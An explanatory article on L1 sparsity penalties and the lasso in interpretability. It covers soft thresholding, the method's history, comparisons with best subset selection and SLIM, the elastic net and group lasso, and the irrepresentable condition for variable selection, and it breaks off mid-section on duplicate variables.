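# L1 regularisation in interpretability: what sparsity penalties do and what they guarantee

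## What are an L1 penalty and a sparse explanation?

An L1 penalty is a term in a training objective, the quantity that training minimises. It equals a constant times the sum of the absolute values of some chosen numbers, and in practice it drives many of them to exactly zero. A set of numbers that are mostly zero is sparse. If each number measures how much one variable, image region or internal feature contributes to a model's output, a sparse set gives a short list of the ones that contribute. The penalty is common in interpretability, the study of how to extract an account of what a trained model has learned, mainly because people can read short lists.

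### Coefficients, loss and penalty

A linear model predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. A linear model of flat prices might be

price = a + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × age + b₃ × distance to the station

The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the model's coefficients. To choose them, an analyst needs a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss in regression is the residual sum of squares, the sum of the squared differences between each flat's real and predicted price. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients with the smallest loss. It almost never gives a coefficient of exactly zero, because even a useless variable, such as the flat's door number, correlates slightly with the prices by chance, and a small coefficient on it lowers the loss slightly.

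A penalty is a second term that depends on the coefficients alone. With an L1 penalty the procedure minimises

loss + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃|)

where λ, the penalty strength, sets how much misfit the analyst will accept in return for smaller coefficients. With λ at zero the answer is that of least squares. As λ rises the coefficients shrink and, typically, one after another drops out. Statisticians call linear regression with this penalty the lasso. Vidaurre, Bielza and Larrañaga (2013), in *A Survey of L1 Regression*, also give an equivalent version in which the sum of absolute values may not exceed a fixed budget, and each budget has its matching λ.

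The L1 penalty on a coefficient depends on the units of its variable. If an extra square metre adds 5,000 euros to a flat's price, an extra square centimetre adds 50 cents, so measuring area in square centimetres makes the penalty ten thousand times smaller. Analysts therefore usually rescale all the variables to a common spread before fitting.

### L0, L1 and L2

Take the vector (3, 0, −4, 0). Its L0 is the count of non-zero entries, which is 2. Its L1 is the sum of absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7. Its L2, in the sense of a sum of squares, is 9 + 16 = 25. (Many textbooks reserve the name "L2 norm" for the square root of that, 5.)

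L0 is the natural measure for someone reading an explanation, since it is the length of the list. But it is awkward to minimise, because 40 candidate variables have 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, about 1.1 trillion. The count also does not change until an entry reaches exactly zero, so it gives no direction to a procedure that improves its answer in small steps. L1 is the usual substitute. Vidaurre and colleagues explain that, among penalties that add up powers of the absolute values, L1 is the closest to L0 that keeps the lasso problem convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest. L1 also favours sparse vectors over spread-out ones. For example, (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) has the same L2 as (3, 0, −4, 0), but its L1 is 10 instead of 7.

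L1 is only a loose substitute for L0. Halving every entry of (3, 0, −4, 0) lowers L1 to 3.5 but leaves L0 at 2. In general, there is no formal relation between the L1 sum and the number of zeros, according to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), and a stronger penalty usually, though not always, gives a sparser answer. An L1 penalty also shrinks the terms it keeps towards zero, as in the halved vector, so the size of a surviving coefficient tends to understate the effect behind it.

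An L2 penalty alone gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but sets none to zero. Combining L1 and L2 penalties gives the elastic net.

### Which numbers are sparse

The L1 penalty can apply to any set of numbers, and researchers have used it on weights, activations, masks and codes. A neural network passes an input through layers of units. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and an activation is the value that a unit takes for a given input. A mask is a grid with one number per pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to keep. A code rebuilds a vector as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed collection, called the dictionary, and the weights in that sum are called the code's activations.

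| The penalty falls on | What "sparse" then means | A field that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficients of a model | The model ignores most input variables, in every case it handles | Genomics |
| The terms of an explanation fitted to another model | The explanation cites few inputs, whatever the model itself uses | Auditing of opaque classifiers |
| The pixels of a mask | A small part of one image stays visible | Computer vision |
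| The activations of a code | Few dictionary directions are active for any one input | Neuroscience |
| The weights of a network | Most possible connections are absent | Network compression |

A zero coefficient means different things in a sparse model and a sparse explanation. If a lasso model has a zero coefficient for age, age has no influence on its predictions, but a neural network may still use age even if a short linear explanation of it gives age a zero. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) use "model-based interpretability" for constraining the model itself and "post hoc interpretability" for explaining it after training. Constraining the model can make its predictions worse, while a post hoc explanation leaves them unchanged but may be wrong about the model.

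Suppose a sparse code has a dictionary of 10,000 directions and uses 20 of them for each input. The explanation of any single input is short, but someone who wants to understand the whole code has to learn all 10,000 directions. Sparse weights also do not imply sparse activations, since a network with few connections can have most of its units active on every input.

### Qualities of an explanation

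An explanation's length is easy to measure but is, on its own, a poor guide to its quality. An explanation should above all be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Murdoch and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model matches the data. A model that predicts badly may still have a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation that seems sensible to an expert may also be false of the model.

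Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. Murdoch and colleagues set a strict standard: the person must be able to work through the model's entire decision process in their head. One of their examples is a list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke within a year, which researchers derived from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Seven rules were enough for competitive accuracy, and a nurse could apply them without a computer. A lasso model that keeps thirty of 10,000 coefficients is extremely sparse, but hardly anyone could work out its predictions unaided.

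Stability is how little an explanation changes when the data, the sampling or the random seed changes. For regression, Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, called a procedure stable if small changes in the data do not drastically change the equations it produces. Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for interpretation, and advise against interpreting the coefficients at all if a small perturbation of the data changes which ones are non-zero.

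An explanation is unique if no other of similar length fits about as well. Uniqueness is different from stability, since a procedure can return the same five variables every time even though a different five would fit about as well. Breiman analysed 330 daily ozone readings from the Los Angeles basin, with eight weather measurements that he expanded into 44 candidate variables by adding squares and products. Stepwise deletion left an equation with five terms, and his own method left one with seven. Their estimated prediction errors were 10.0 and 9.0, respectively. Both equations contained a strong term in the square of surface temperature, with nearly the same coefficient, but they otherwise had little in common. The longer equation predicted somewhat better, but the difference is too small to show that the other equation's variables are irrelevant.

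Causal meaning is the hardest to establish. A causal claim is a claim that changing one thing will change another, and an explanation can suggest one about the model (changing this input changes the output) or about the world. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a readable model had learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which lowered their risk. The researchers read the model correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthma patients who needed care.

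### From seismic traces to the lasso

The mathematics is much older than its use for explanation. In 1809 Gauss discussed a principle of Boscovich and Laplace for solving a system with more equations than unknowns by minimising the sum of the absolute errors. He observed that, except in special cases, the solution must satisfy exactly as many equations as there are unknowns, so the errors in those equations are zero.

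Claerbout and Muir (1973), in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, quote the passage while arguing for the use of absolute errors in geophysics, where they were concerned about blunders in the data. In one example, three days of an experiment yield 2.17, 2.14 and 1638.03. The mean, which minimises squared differences, is about 547, while the median, which minimises absolute differences, is 2.17. In another, a straight line is fitted to three scattered points by minimising absolute differences, and at least one best line always runs through two of them. Both examples take absolute values of the errors, so the zeros mark data points that the model fits exactly, not variables that it leaves out.

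Seismologists also expected most of the unknowns themselves to be zero. A seismic survey sends sound into the ground and records the echoes from the boundaries between layers of rock, so a record of reflectivity against depth should be zero except for a few spikes. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007) credits Claerbout and Muir with first proposing L1 for recovering such a record, and adds that others spent the next decade adapting the idea to noisy observations. The method in *Sparse Spike Inversion Predicts Lateral Variation of Porosity* picks the reflectivity record with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that agree with the measured spectrum over a certain band and with set limits on the rock's acoustic impedance. The sparsity here expressed a belief that the ground has few layer boundaries, and was not meant to make the answer easier for people to read.

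Statisticians came to the idea while trying to handle regressions with too many variables. The standard remedy, subset selection, keeps some variables and drops the rest. Breiman argued that a smaller equation can predict better, because each extra coefficient adds variance, and that if 40 variables can be cut to five without losing accuracy, the analyst may have learned which ones matter. But subset selection is unstable. Breiman wrote that with 100 cases and 40 variables, removing a single case usually leads to different subsets. Ridge regression is stable but keeps every variable, so its equation is no simpler than the original.

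Breiman's compromise was the non-negative garrote. It starts from the least-squares coefficients, multiplies each by a non-negative factor, and limits the sum of the factors. As the limit tightens, more factors reach zero and the remaining coefficients shrink.

Breiman's garrote depends on the signs and sizes of the least-squares coefficients, which Robert Tibshirani saw behave poorly when variables correlate strongly or the model overfits. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) instead put the limit directly on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". He wanted to improve prediction accuracy, since smaller coefficients trade a little bias for a reduction in variance. He also wanted models that are easier to interpret, since an analyst with many predictors often wants the smaller subset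 with the strongest effects. He wrote that the method tends to produce coefficients that are exactly zero "and hence gives interpretable models". The simulations in the paper measure prediction error and count zeros, so the step from zeros to interpretability remains an assumption.

Tibshirani's first real example shows why the lasso is appealing and why its selections should be interpreted with care. He used data from men about to have their prostates removed to model the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, from eight clinical measurements. The lasso kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection chose the same three. Tibshirani then refitted the lasso to 200 resampled versions of the data. The central 90% of the refitted coefficients excluded zero for cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion,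 but included zero for prostate weight, even though the lasso had originally selected it.

### When the underlying relation is sparse

Murdoch and colleagues say that a practitioner can impose sparsity when they believe the relationship under study depends on a sparse set of signals. If that belief is right and the practitioner captures the form of the sparsity, which Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult, a sparse model can predict better, be easier to describe faithfully and give its audience more relevant insight.

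Simulations in the lasso paper support this condition, at least for prediction. Tibshirani generated data sets of 20 observations and eight variables and compared the median error of several methods. When one variable had a large effect and the other seven had none, the median error was 0.64 for subset selection, 1.02 for the lasso and 3.53 for ridge regression. When all eight variables had the same modest effect, the order reversed, with ridge regression at 2.30, the lasso at 4.87 and subset selection at 9.05.

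When the lasso sets a coefficient to zero, that is weak evidence that the variable does not matter. On average, it set 2.3 of the eight coefficients to zero in the setting where every variable mattered, and only 3.9 in the setting where seven did not. These figures, like the lasso errors above, are for one of his three ways of choosing the penalty strength.

Analysts often have to judge whether the condition holds. It is easy to accept for echoes from rock layers, but in much of social science it is hard to believe that any coefficient is exactly zero, since most things have some small influence on most outcomes. Defenders of the lasso reasonably argue that no method can recover a dense truth from scarce data, so assuming sparsity loses little. This argument is weaker with more data, and Vidaurre and colleagues recommend ridge regression when the truth is dense and there are enough data.

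Sparsity can also be justified by the reader's limited attention, regardless of how the world works. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of gene expression in fruit flies and roundworms that used sparsity penalties to reduce the interactions to a number that fits in a heatmap, so that statisticians and biologists could discuss them and pick candidates for experiments. Limited attention seems a sound reason to shorten a list used to decide what to test next, but it is no reason to think that the omitted genes play no part.

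## Why does an L1 penalty set some numbers exactly to zero?

L1 and L2 penalties both pull coefficients towards zero, but only L1 regularly leaves some of them exactly there. The difference comes from how they penalise very small coefficients. With a penalty strength λ of 1, a coefficient of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to an L2 penalty and 0.01 to an L1 penalty. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Sparsity and L1 regularization* explain the effect in terms of slopes. Moving a coefficient slightly away from zero can usually reduce the training error a little. The L2 penalty is flat at zero, so a small move adds almost nothing to it and almost always lowers the sum of error and penalty. The L1 penalty rises at the rate λ as soon as the coefficient leaves zero, so the coefficient stays at zero unless the error falls faster than that.

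### The corners of the diamond

Tibshirani explained the zeros with a picture in which two coefficients, b₁ and b₂, are the axes of a plane. Points with the same loss form an ellipse around the least-squares solution, and larger ellipses mean worse fits. The constrained form of the lasso requires |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ t, which limits the solution to a diamond with its four corners on the axes. If the least-squares solution lies outside the diamond, the lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches it. That point is often a corner, where one of the coefficients is zero. The constraint for ridge regression, b₁² + b₂² ≤ t, gives a disc, which has no corners, so the ellipse first touches it on an axis only by coincidence.

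The ellipse can also touch the diamond along a side. Suppose two uncorrelated variables on the same scale have least-squares coefficients of 3.0 and 2.8. With a budget of 4, the lasso gives 2.1 and 1.9, and the second coefficient reaches zero only when the budget has fallen to 0.2. So L1 easily drops the smaller of two clearly unequal effects, but it drops one of two similar effects only after shrinking both almost to zero.

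Tibshirani also noticed from the geometry that, with three or more correlated variables, a lasso coefficient can have the opposite sign to the least-squares coefficient for the same variable. This matters to anyone who reads the sign as the direction of an effect.

### Soft thresholding

The case of a single coefficient can be solved by hand. Let b be its least-squares estimate and β the value to choose, and minimise

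½(b − β)² + λ|β|

The first term measures how much worse the fit gets when we move away from b. If the variables are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the lasso problem splits into one such problem per coefficient.

For positive β, the slope of the expression is β − b + λ, which is zero at β = b − λ. This solution is positive only if b is greater than λ. For negative β, the slope is β − b − λ, which is zero at β = b + λ, and this solution is negative only if b is less than −λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises in both directions from zero, so its minimum is at zero. The solution is therefore found by moving b towards zero by λ and stopping if it reaches zero, a rule statisticians call soft thresholding.

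When variables correlate, applying the rule once no longer gives the answer. Coordinate descent, a common algorithm, applies it to one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the coefficients until they stop changing.

Here is the rule with λ = 0.5, next to an L2 penalty of ½λβ² and a flat charge of λ for each non-zero term:

| Least-squares estimate | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Charge per non-zero term |
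|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |

The L2 penalty divides every estimate by 1 + λ, here 1.5, so no nonzero estimate becomes zero. The flat penalty adds 0.5 to the objective for each estimate kept, while setting an estimate b to zero adds ½b². Setting 1.2 to zero would add 0.72, so it is kept, but setting −0.4 to zero adds only 0.08, so it is dropped. The flat penalty leaves an estimate unchanged if its size exceeds √(2λ), which is 1 here, and sets smaller estimates to zero.

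The L1 penalty both selects and shrinks. In this example, it removes the third term and reduces each of the others by 0.5, which is 17% of the larger estimate and 42% of the smaller one. A single constant, λ, controls both effects, so removing an estimate of −0.4 requires a λ of at least 0.4, which also shrinks every remaining estimate by at least 0.4.

In practice, this often makes lasso models include more variables than they need. An analyst who tunes λ for prediction will keep it low to avoid shrinking the real effects, and a low λ lets noise variables in. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) describes this problem and its reverse, in which a higher λ removes the noise variables but also drops true predictors. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2014) adds that varying λ yields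 models with any number of variables, but each has substantial extra shrinkage that a direct limit on that number would not impose.

Shrinkage is useful because it stops a tiny change in the data from making a coefficient jump. Under a fixed penalty for each non-zero coefficient, an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0, while one of 1.01 stays at 1.01. Under soft thresholding, 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 0.01. A tiny change in the data can still alter which coefficients are non-zero, but it barely changes the predictions.

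Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, describe a related benefit of the lasso. The effective degrees of freedom of a procedure measure how closely its fit can follow the noise in the data. For the lasso, they equal the expected number of variables selected. For best subset selection, which finds the subset of a given size with the smallest squared error, they can be much larger than the number of variables, because the search can pick whichever of many subsets happens to fit the noise. A five-variable equation found by exhaustive search may therefore be statistically more complex than its size suggests.

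### Why not penalise the count?

Best subset selection limits the number of nonzero coefficients directly, but there are too many subsets to check one by one. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to keep the running time manageable as the number of variables grows. Hastie and colleagues write that for many years statisticians thought it infeasible beyond thirty-odd variables.

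The L1 constraint is a convex relaxation of a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. It replaces a non-convex set of allowed solutions with a larger, convex one. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose at most one of two coefficients may be non-zero, and neither may exceed 1 in size. The allowed points form a cross along the axes, and the smallest convex set containing it is the diamond |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1. Bertsimas and colleagues show that, more generally, if at most k coefficients may be non-zero and none may exceed M in size, the smallest convex set contains every vector whose entries are at most M in size and whose absolute values sum to at most kM. The lasso keeps the limit on the sum and drops the limit on each entry.

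The L1 penalty also makes it easy to follow the solution as λ changes. In the example above, the third term drops out at λ = 0.4, the second at 1.2 and the first at 3.0, and between those values the remaining coefficients change linearly with λ. Lasso paths consist of straight segments even when the variables are correlated. According to Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, the LARS algorithm uses this to compute the entire path with about as much computation as one least-squares fit, which gives the analyst a series of models to compare.

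Hastie and colleagues timed methods for selecting variables on problems with 500 observations and 100 variables. The lasso took 0.009 seconds for 100 values of λ. Forward stepwise selection, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, took 0.8 seconds for models of up to 50 variables. Best subset selection took about two hours for the same 50 sizes, even with a three-minute limit for each size.

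### Exact methods

Best subset selection can now be practical, though. Bertsimas and colleagues gave each variable a switch set to 0 or 1, forced the variable's coefficient to zero when its switch was 0, and limited how many switches could be 1. This turns the problem into mixed integer optimisation, which commercial solvers can handle. They estimated that better algorithms and hardware together made such solvers about 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014.

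A solver of this kind tracks the best subset found so far and a lower bound on the error that any subset could achieve. When the two meet, the subset is proved optimal. If the analyst stops early, the gap between them shows how much better, at most, another subset could be. On a diabetes data set with 350 observations and 64 variables, the solver found the best six-variable and seven-variable models within seconds, but took 10 to 20 minutes to prove they were the best. The proof applies only to the fit on one sample, and another subset may fit that sample nearly as well and may fit best on a new one.

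Exact methods also let an analyst build in requirements that an L1 penalty cannot express. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, developed a method called SLIM for point scores that a doctor can add up by hand. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + C₀ × number of non-zero coefficients + ε × sum of absolute values

with every coefficient a whole number, typically from −10 to 10. C₀ has a plain meaning: it is the most accuracy that the method will give up to remove one term. The L1 term is too weak to affect accuracy or sparsity. It is there to break ties, since scores of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ classify everyone identically and the first is easier to use.

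Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, using the records of 1,922 patients. The doctors wanted at most five terms, a false positive rate of at most 20%, and no coefficient whose sign contradicted medical knowledge. The score adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if that index is at least 40. It subtracts 6 for being female, and predicts apnoea if the total is above 1.

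In cross-validation, which tests each model on patients left out of its training, the score detected 61.4% of the apnoea cases. The best lasso model that met the same requirements detected 29.3%. Ridge regression detected 66.0%, but used 30 terms. The lasso model missed so many cases because it predicts apnoea only for men who both snore and have hypertension. It adds 0.13 for snoring and 0.12 for hypertension, subtracts 0.26 for being female and a constant 0.17, and predicts apnoea if the total is above zero.

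This comparison overstates how much worse L1 performs. SLIM minimised the number of errors under hard constraints, whereas the lasso minimised a smooth substitute for that number, and the researchers then searched 39,000 settings for models that happened to meet the constraints. The lasso model also had a lower false positive rate, 8.6% against SLIM's 20.9%. Still, a lasso model needed at least eight terms to match SLIM's sensitivity under the limits on signs and false positives. In a separate test on 8,124 mushrooms, both methods distinguished poisonous from edible without error, SLIM with seven coefficients and the lasso with 21.

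Even a five-term score is easy to misdescribe. The doctors paraphrased theirs as a rule that predicts apnoea for a woman if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is either 60 or older or has hypertension. But a woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the score predicts apnoea for her even though the rule does not.

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which presents a successor to SLIM, RiskSLIM, points out that SLIM gives no probabilities and performs well only at the balance of missed cases and false alarms it was optimised for. Ustun and Rudin also found that the lasso tended to be more accurate than SLIM on some data sets once models grew longer, which they attribute to SLIM's restriction to whole numbers.

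### Best subsets, stepwise selection and the lasso

In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, best subset selection generally predicted better than both the lasso and stepwise selection. Hastie and colleagues, including Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso, repeated the comparison with noisier data. The earlier simulations had used signal-to-noise ratios of about 2 to 10, where the ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. At a ratio of 6, a perfect model explains 86% of the variance, which Hastie and colleagues call unheard of in their experience. They suggest that 20% is more typical of noisy observational data, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25.

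Their simulations covered signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. The lasso predicted better when the signal was weak, and best subset selection predicted better when it was strong. In one set of runs with moderately correlated variables, best subset selection overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations and 10 variables, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations and 100 variables. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 observations, it often did not overtake the lasso at any ratio tested, although the three-minute limit may have hurt its results. Stepwise selection did about as well as best subset selection throughout. It had looked poor in the earlier study because Bertsimas and colleagues had chosen the number of steps by a different criterion.

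The best method overall was a relaxed lasso, which averages the lasso coefficients with least-squares coefficients refitted to the same variables. For the estimates in the table above, an equal average gives 2.75, 0.95 and 0. Because the analyst can tune the average, the relaxed lasso can shrink coefficients heavily when the data are noisy and hardly at all when they are not. It also selected fewer variables than the ordinary lasso, except when the signal was weak. The journal version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2020), makes the slightly weaker claim that the relaxed lasso performs "nearly" as well as best subset selection when the signal is strong.

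The common description of the lasso as a fast approximation to best subset selection fits noiseless problems, where the aim is to find the sparsest exact solution to a set of equations. These results suggest that it fits noisy data less well, because the two procedures trade bias against variance differently and the exact best subset solution often predicts less accurately. But the study measured only prediction, and Hastie and colleagues say the methods might rank differently if judged on whether they find the true variables. *Sparse regression* (2020), which also took false detections into account, was more favourable to integer optimisation and described its computing time as substantial but often practical.

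### The Laplace prior

The L1 penalty also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before seeing the data, an analyst believes each coefficient comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|β|). It has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

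½ × residual sum of squares + λ × sum of absolute values

so the lasso solution is the posterior mode, the single most probable set of coefficients in terms of density. Ridge regression corresponds in the same way to a normal prior.

The Laplace prior that corresponds to the lasso is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any coefficient being exactly zero. With λ = 0.5, only about 5% of draws from it fall within 0.1 of zero. Using the lasso therefore doesn't amount to assuming that most coefficients are zero. The sparsity comes from reporting the posterior mode. The posterior mean of a coefficient is generally not zero, even when the mode is.

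The "spike and slab" prior does express this belief, putting some probability on exactly zero and spreading the rest over a normal distribution. The University of Edinburgh notes point out that even with this prior, proper Bayesian predictions depend on all the variables, because they average over every plausible set of coefficients, including those in which a given variable matters. The notes mention that Radford Neal used a Bayesian method that selected no features to win a 2003 challenge designed to test feature selection. On this view, analysts add sparsity to save resources or make a model easier to read, and a zero in the lasso solution does not give the probability that the variable is irrelevant.

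### Units and axes

Because the penalty depends on units, analysts usually rescale variables to a common spread, but this choice also affects which coefficients become zero. Suppose two uncorrelated yes-or-no conditions each raise an outcome by 1 unit, but one affects half the patients and the other affects 1% of them. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so their coefficients after rescaling are also 0.5 and about 0.1. Soft thresholding with λ = 0.2 keeps the common condition and drops the rare one, even though each has the same effect on a patient who has it.

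The choice of axes matters even more. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Its L2 norm is still 1, but its L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41 and its count of non-zero entries from 1 to 2. Suppose an outcome depends only on the difference between a pupil's maths and reading scores. An analyst who enters the two scores needs two non-zero coefficients, while one who enters their sum and difference, scaled to make the change a rotation, needs only one. The two analysts would get identical predictions with no penalty or with an L2 penalty. With an L1 penalty, their predictions would generally differ, and they would also report different numbers of non-zero coefficients.

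Using the penalty therefore assumes that the chosen axes are the meaningful ones. This assumption is often reasonable for variables like age or blood pressure, which people already treat as separate quantities. It needs justification for the internal activations of a neural network, because nobody chose what each unit should represent.

### The elastic net and the group lasso

The elastic net adds an L2 penalty to the lasso, which fixes how the lasso handles duplicate variables. Suppose two columns of data are identical and their coefficients should sum to 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the lasso has no unique solution, and an algorithm may return any of them. Their sums of squares are 4, 2 and 4, so a small L2 penalty makes (1, 1) the only solution. Zou and Hastie prove that the elastic net always gives identical variables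 equal coefficients, and that two coefficients with the same sign get closer as the correlation between their variables approaches 1.

The elastic net was motivated partly by gene expression data, which can cover thousands of genes but often has fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway can be strongly correlated, and the lasso tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily. It also cannot select more genes than there are samples. The elastic net can keep the whole group, but the list of selected genes is then longer.

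Combining L1 and L2 penalties shrinks the coefficients twice. In the worked example, adding an L2 penalty of the same strength as the L1 penalty turns 2.5 and 0.7 into 1.67 and 0.47. Zou and Hastie call this version naive and correct it by multiplying the coefficients by 1 plus the L2 strength, which restores 2.5 and 0.7. The corrected elastic net therefore differs from the lasso only when variables are correlated.

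The lasso can also split up coefficients that belong together, which the group lasso is designed to address. To put a patient's blood type into a regression, an analyst usually picks one type as the baseline and adds a yes-or-no column for each of the other three. The lasso may keep one column and drop the other two, and which ones it drops can depend on the choice of baseline. The group lasso instead penalises the sum of the lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, usually weighted for group size, where a vector's length is the square root of its sum of squares. This penalty acts like L1 across groups, so whole groups drop out, but it favours no particular axis within a group.

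Soft thresholding then applies to the length of the vector. With λ = 1 and no weights, a group with estimates (3, 4) has length 5, which shrinks to 4 and gives (2.4, 3.2). A group with estimates (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is less than λ, so both numbers become zero. The analyst has to decide which numbers form a group, but no longer has to assume that each axis within a group is meaningful.

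## When does the lasso pick the right variables?

A lasso model can predict well even if it keeps the wrong variables, because a variable that merely correlates with something that matters can still carry information about the outcome. Support recovery is a stricter aim. It assumes that a true linear equation generated the data, and it succeeds only if the lasso keeps exactly the variables with nonzero coefficients in that equation. Even the true equation may not show what causes the outcome, because it may not describe how the outcome would change if someone changed a variable.

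Predicting well and selecting the right variables call for different penalty strengths. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used data from 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, covering the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production in each sample. They left unchanged six of the 200 genes most strongly associated with production, and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples so that any link between those genes and production was due to chance. When they chose λ by cross-validation, which tunes it for prediction, the lasso kept 14 of the shuffled genes. Raising λ did not solve the problem, because three of the six unshuffled genes did not stand out from the shuffled ones at any penalty strength.

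### The irrepresentable condition

More data do not always help the lasso pick the right variables. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when it finds the true support as the sample grows. They also require the coefficients to have the correct signs, since a model with a reversed sign is misleading.

Their answer depends on how well the relevant variables can reproduce the irrelevant ones. Take an irrelevant variable and regress it on all the relevant ones. Multiply each coefficient in that regression by +1 if the relevant variable has a positive effect on the outcome and by −1 if it has a negative effect, then add up the results. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable. In symbols, let C₁₁ be the covariance matrix of the relevant variables, C₂₁ the covariances of the irrelevant variables with the relevant ones, and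 s the list of true signs. The irrepresentable condition is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s| < 1

for every entry. For a fixed number of variables, Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is sufficient and, apart from borderline cases, necessary. The necessity holds even for an analyst who could somehow pick the best λ for each data set.

In their example, x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and a third variable is mostly a mixture of them:

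x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. The outcome depends only on x₁ and x₂. If their coefficients are 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. If they are −2 and 3, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the condition holds. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the lasso picked up x₃ first in the former case and never dropped it, while in the latter it set the coefficient of x₃ to zero at a suitable λ.

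The lasso fails here because it keeps a coefficient at zero unless moving it lowers the error faster than λ. If we minimise half the mean squared error plus the penalty, that rate is the variable's covariance with the residuals, the part of the outcome that the model has not explained. For a variable with a positive coefficient, shrinkage stops where this covariance equals λ. If the lasso kept only x₁ and x₂, both with positive coefficients, the residuals would have a covariance of λ with each of them, and therefore ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4/3 λ with x₃. This exceeds λ, so x₃ has to enter the model.

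With unlimited data and λ = 0.5, the lasso gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ coefficients of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, when the true ones are 2, 3 and 0. It gives weight to the irrelevant x₃ because one unit of x₃ can replace two-thirds of a unit of each of the others, with a penalty of 1 instead of 4/3. For smaller λ the coefficients are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. They approach the true values as λ falls, but the third stays above zero until λ reaches zero. The lasso can therefore estimate every coefficient accurately and still select the wrong variables.

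An analyst cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on the true support and signs. Zhao and Yu show that it holds whenever all correlations between variables are below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant variables. This limit is 0.11 for five relevant variables and 0.05 for ten, which few observational data sets would meet. But the limit is for the worst case, and the condition can also hold at higher correlations. For example, it holds for any number of relevant variables when the variables form a sequence and the correlation between two of them shrinks by the same factor with each further step between them.

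To see how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how often it held when all the true effects were positive:

| Number of variables | One-eighth relevant | One-quarter relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

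Random matrices are a poor guide to any particular data set, but these results suggest that with hundreds of variables the condition holds only if very few of them are relevant or the pattern of correlations is favourable. In another simulation, with 32 variables, five of them relevant, and little noise, Zhao and Yu searched the entire lasso path for a model with the right signs. They nearly always found one when the largest total was below 0.8, and rarely when it was above 1.3.

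### Duplicates and near-duplicates

If two variables are identical, the data can't show which one is right. Suppose their coefficients should sum to 2. The L1 penalty rules out a split such as (3, −1), whose L1 norm is 4, but it doesn't distinguish between non-negative splits, which all have norm 2. If only one of the duplicates is truly relevant, the total in the irrepresentable condition is 1.

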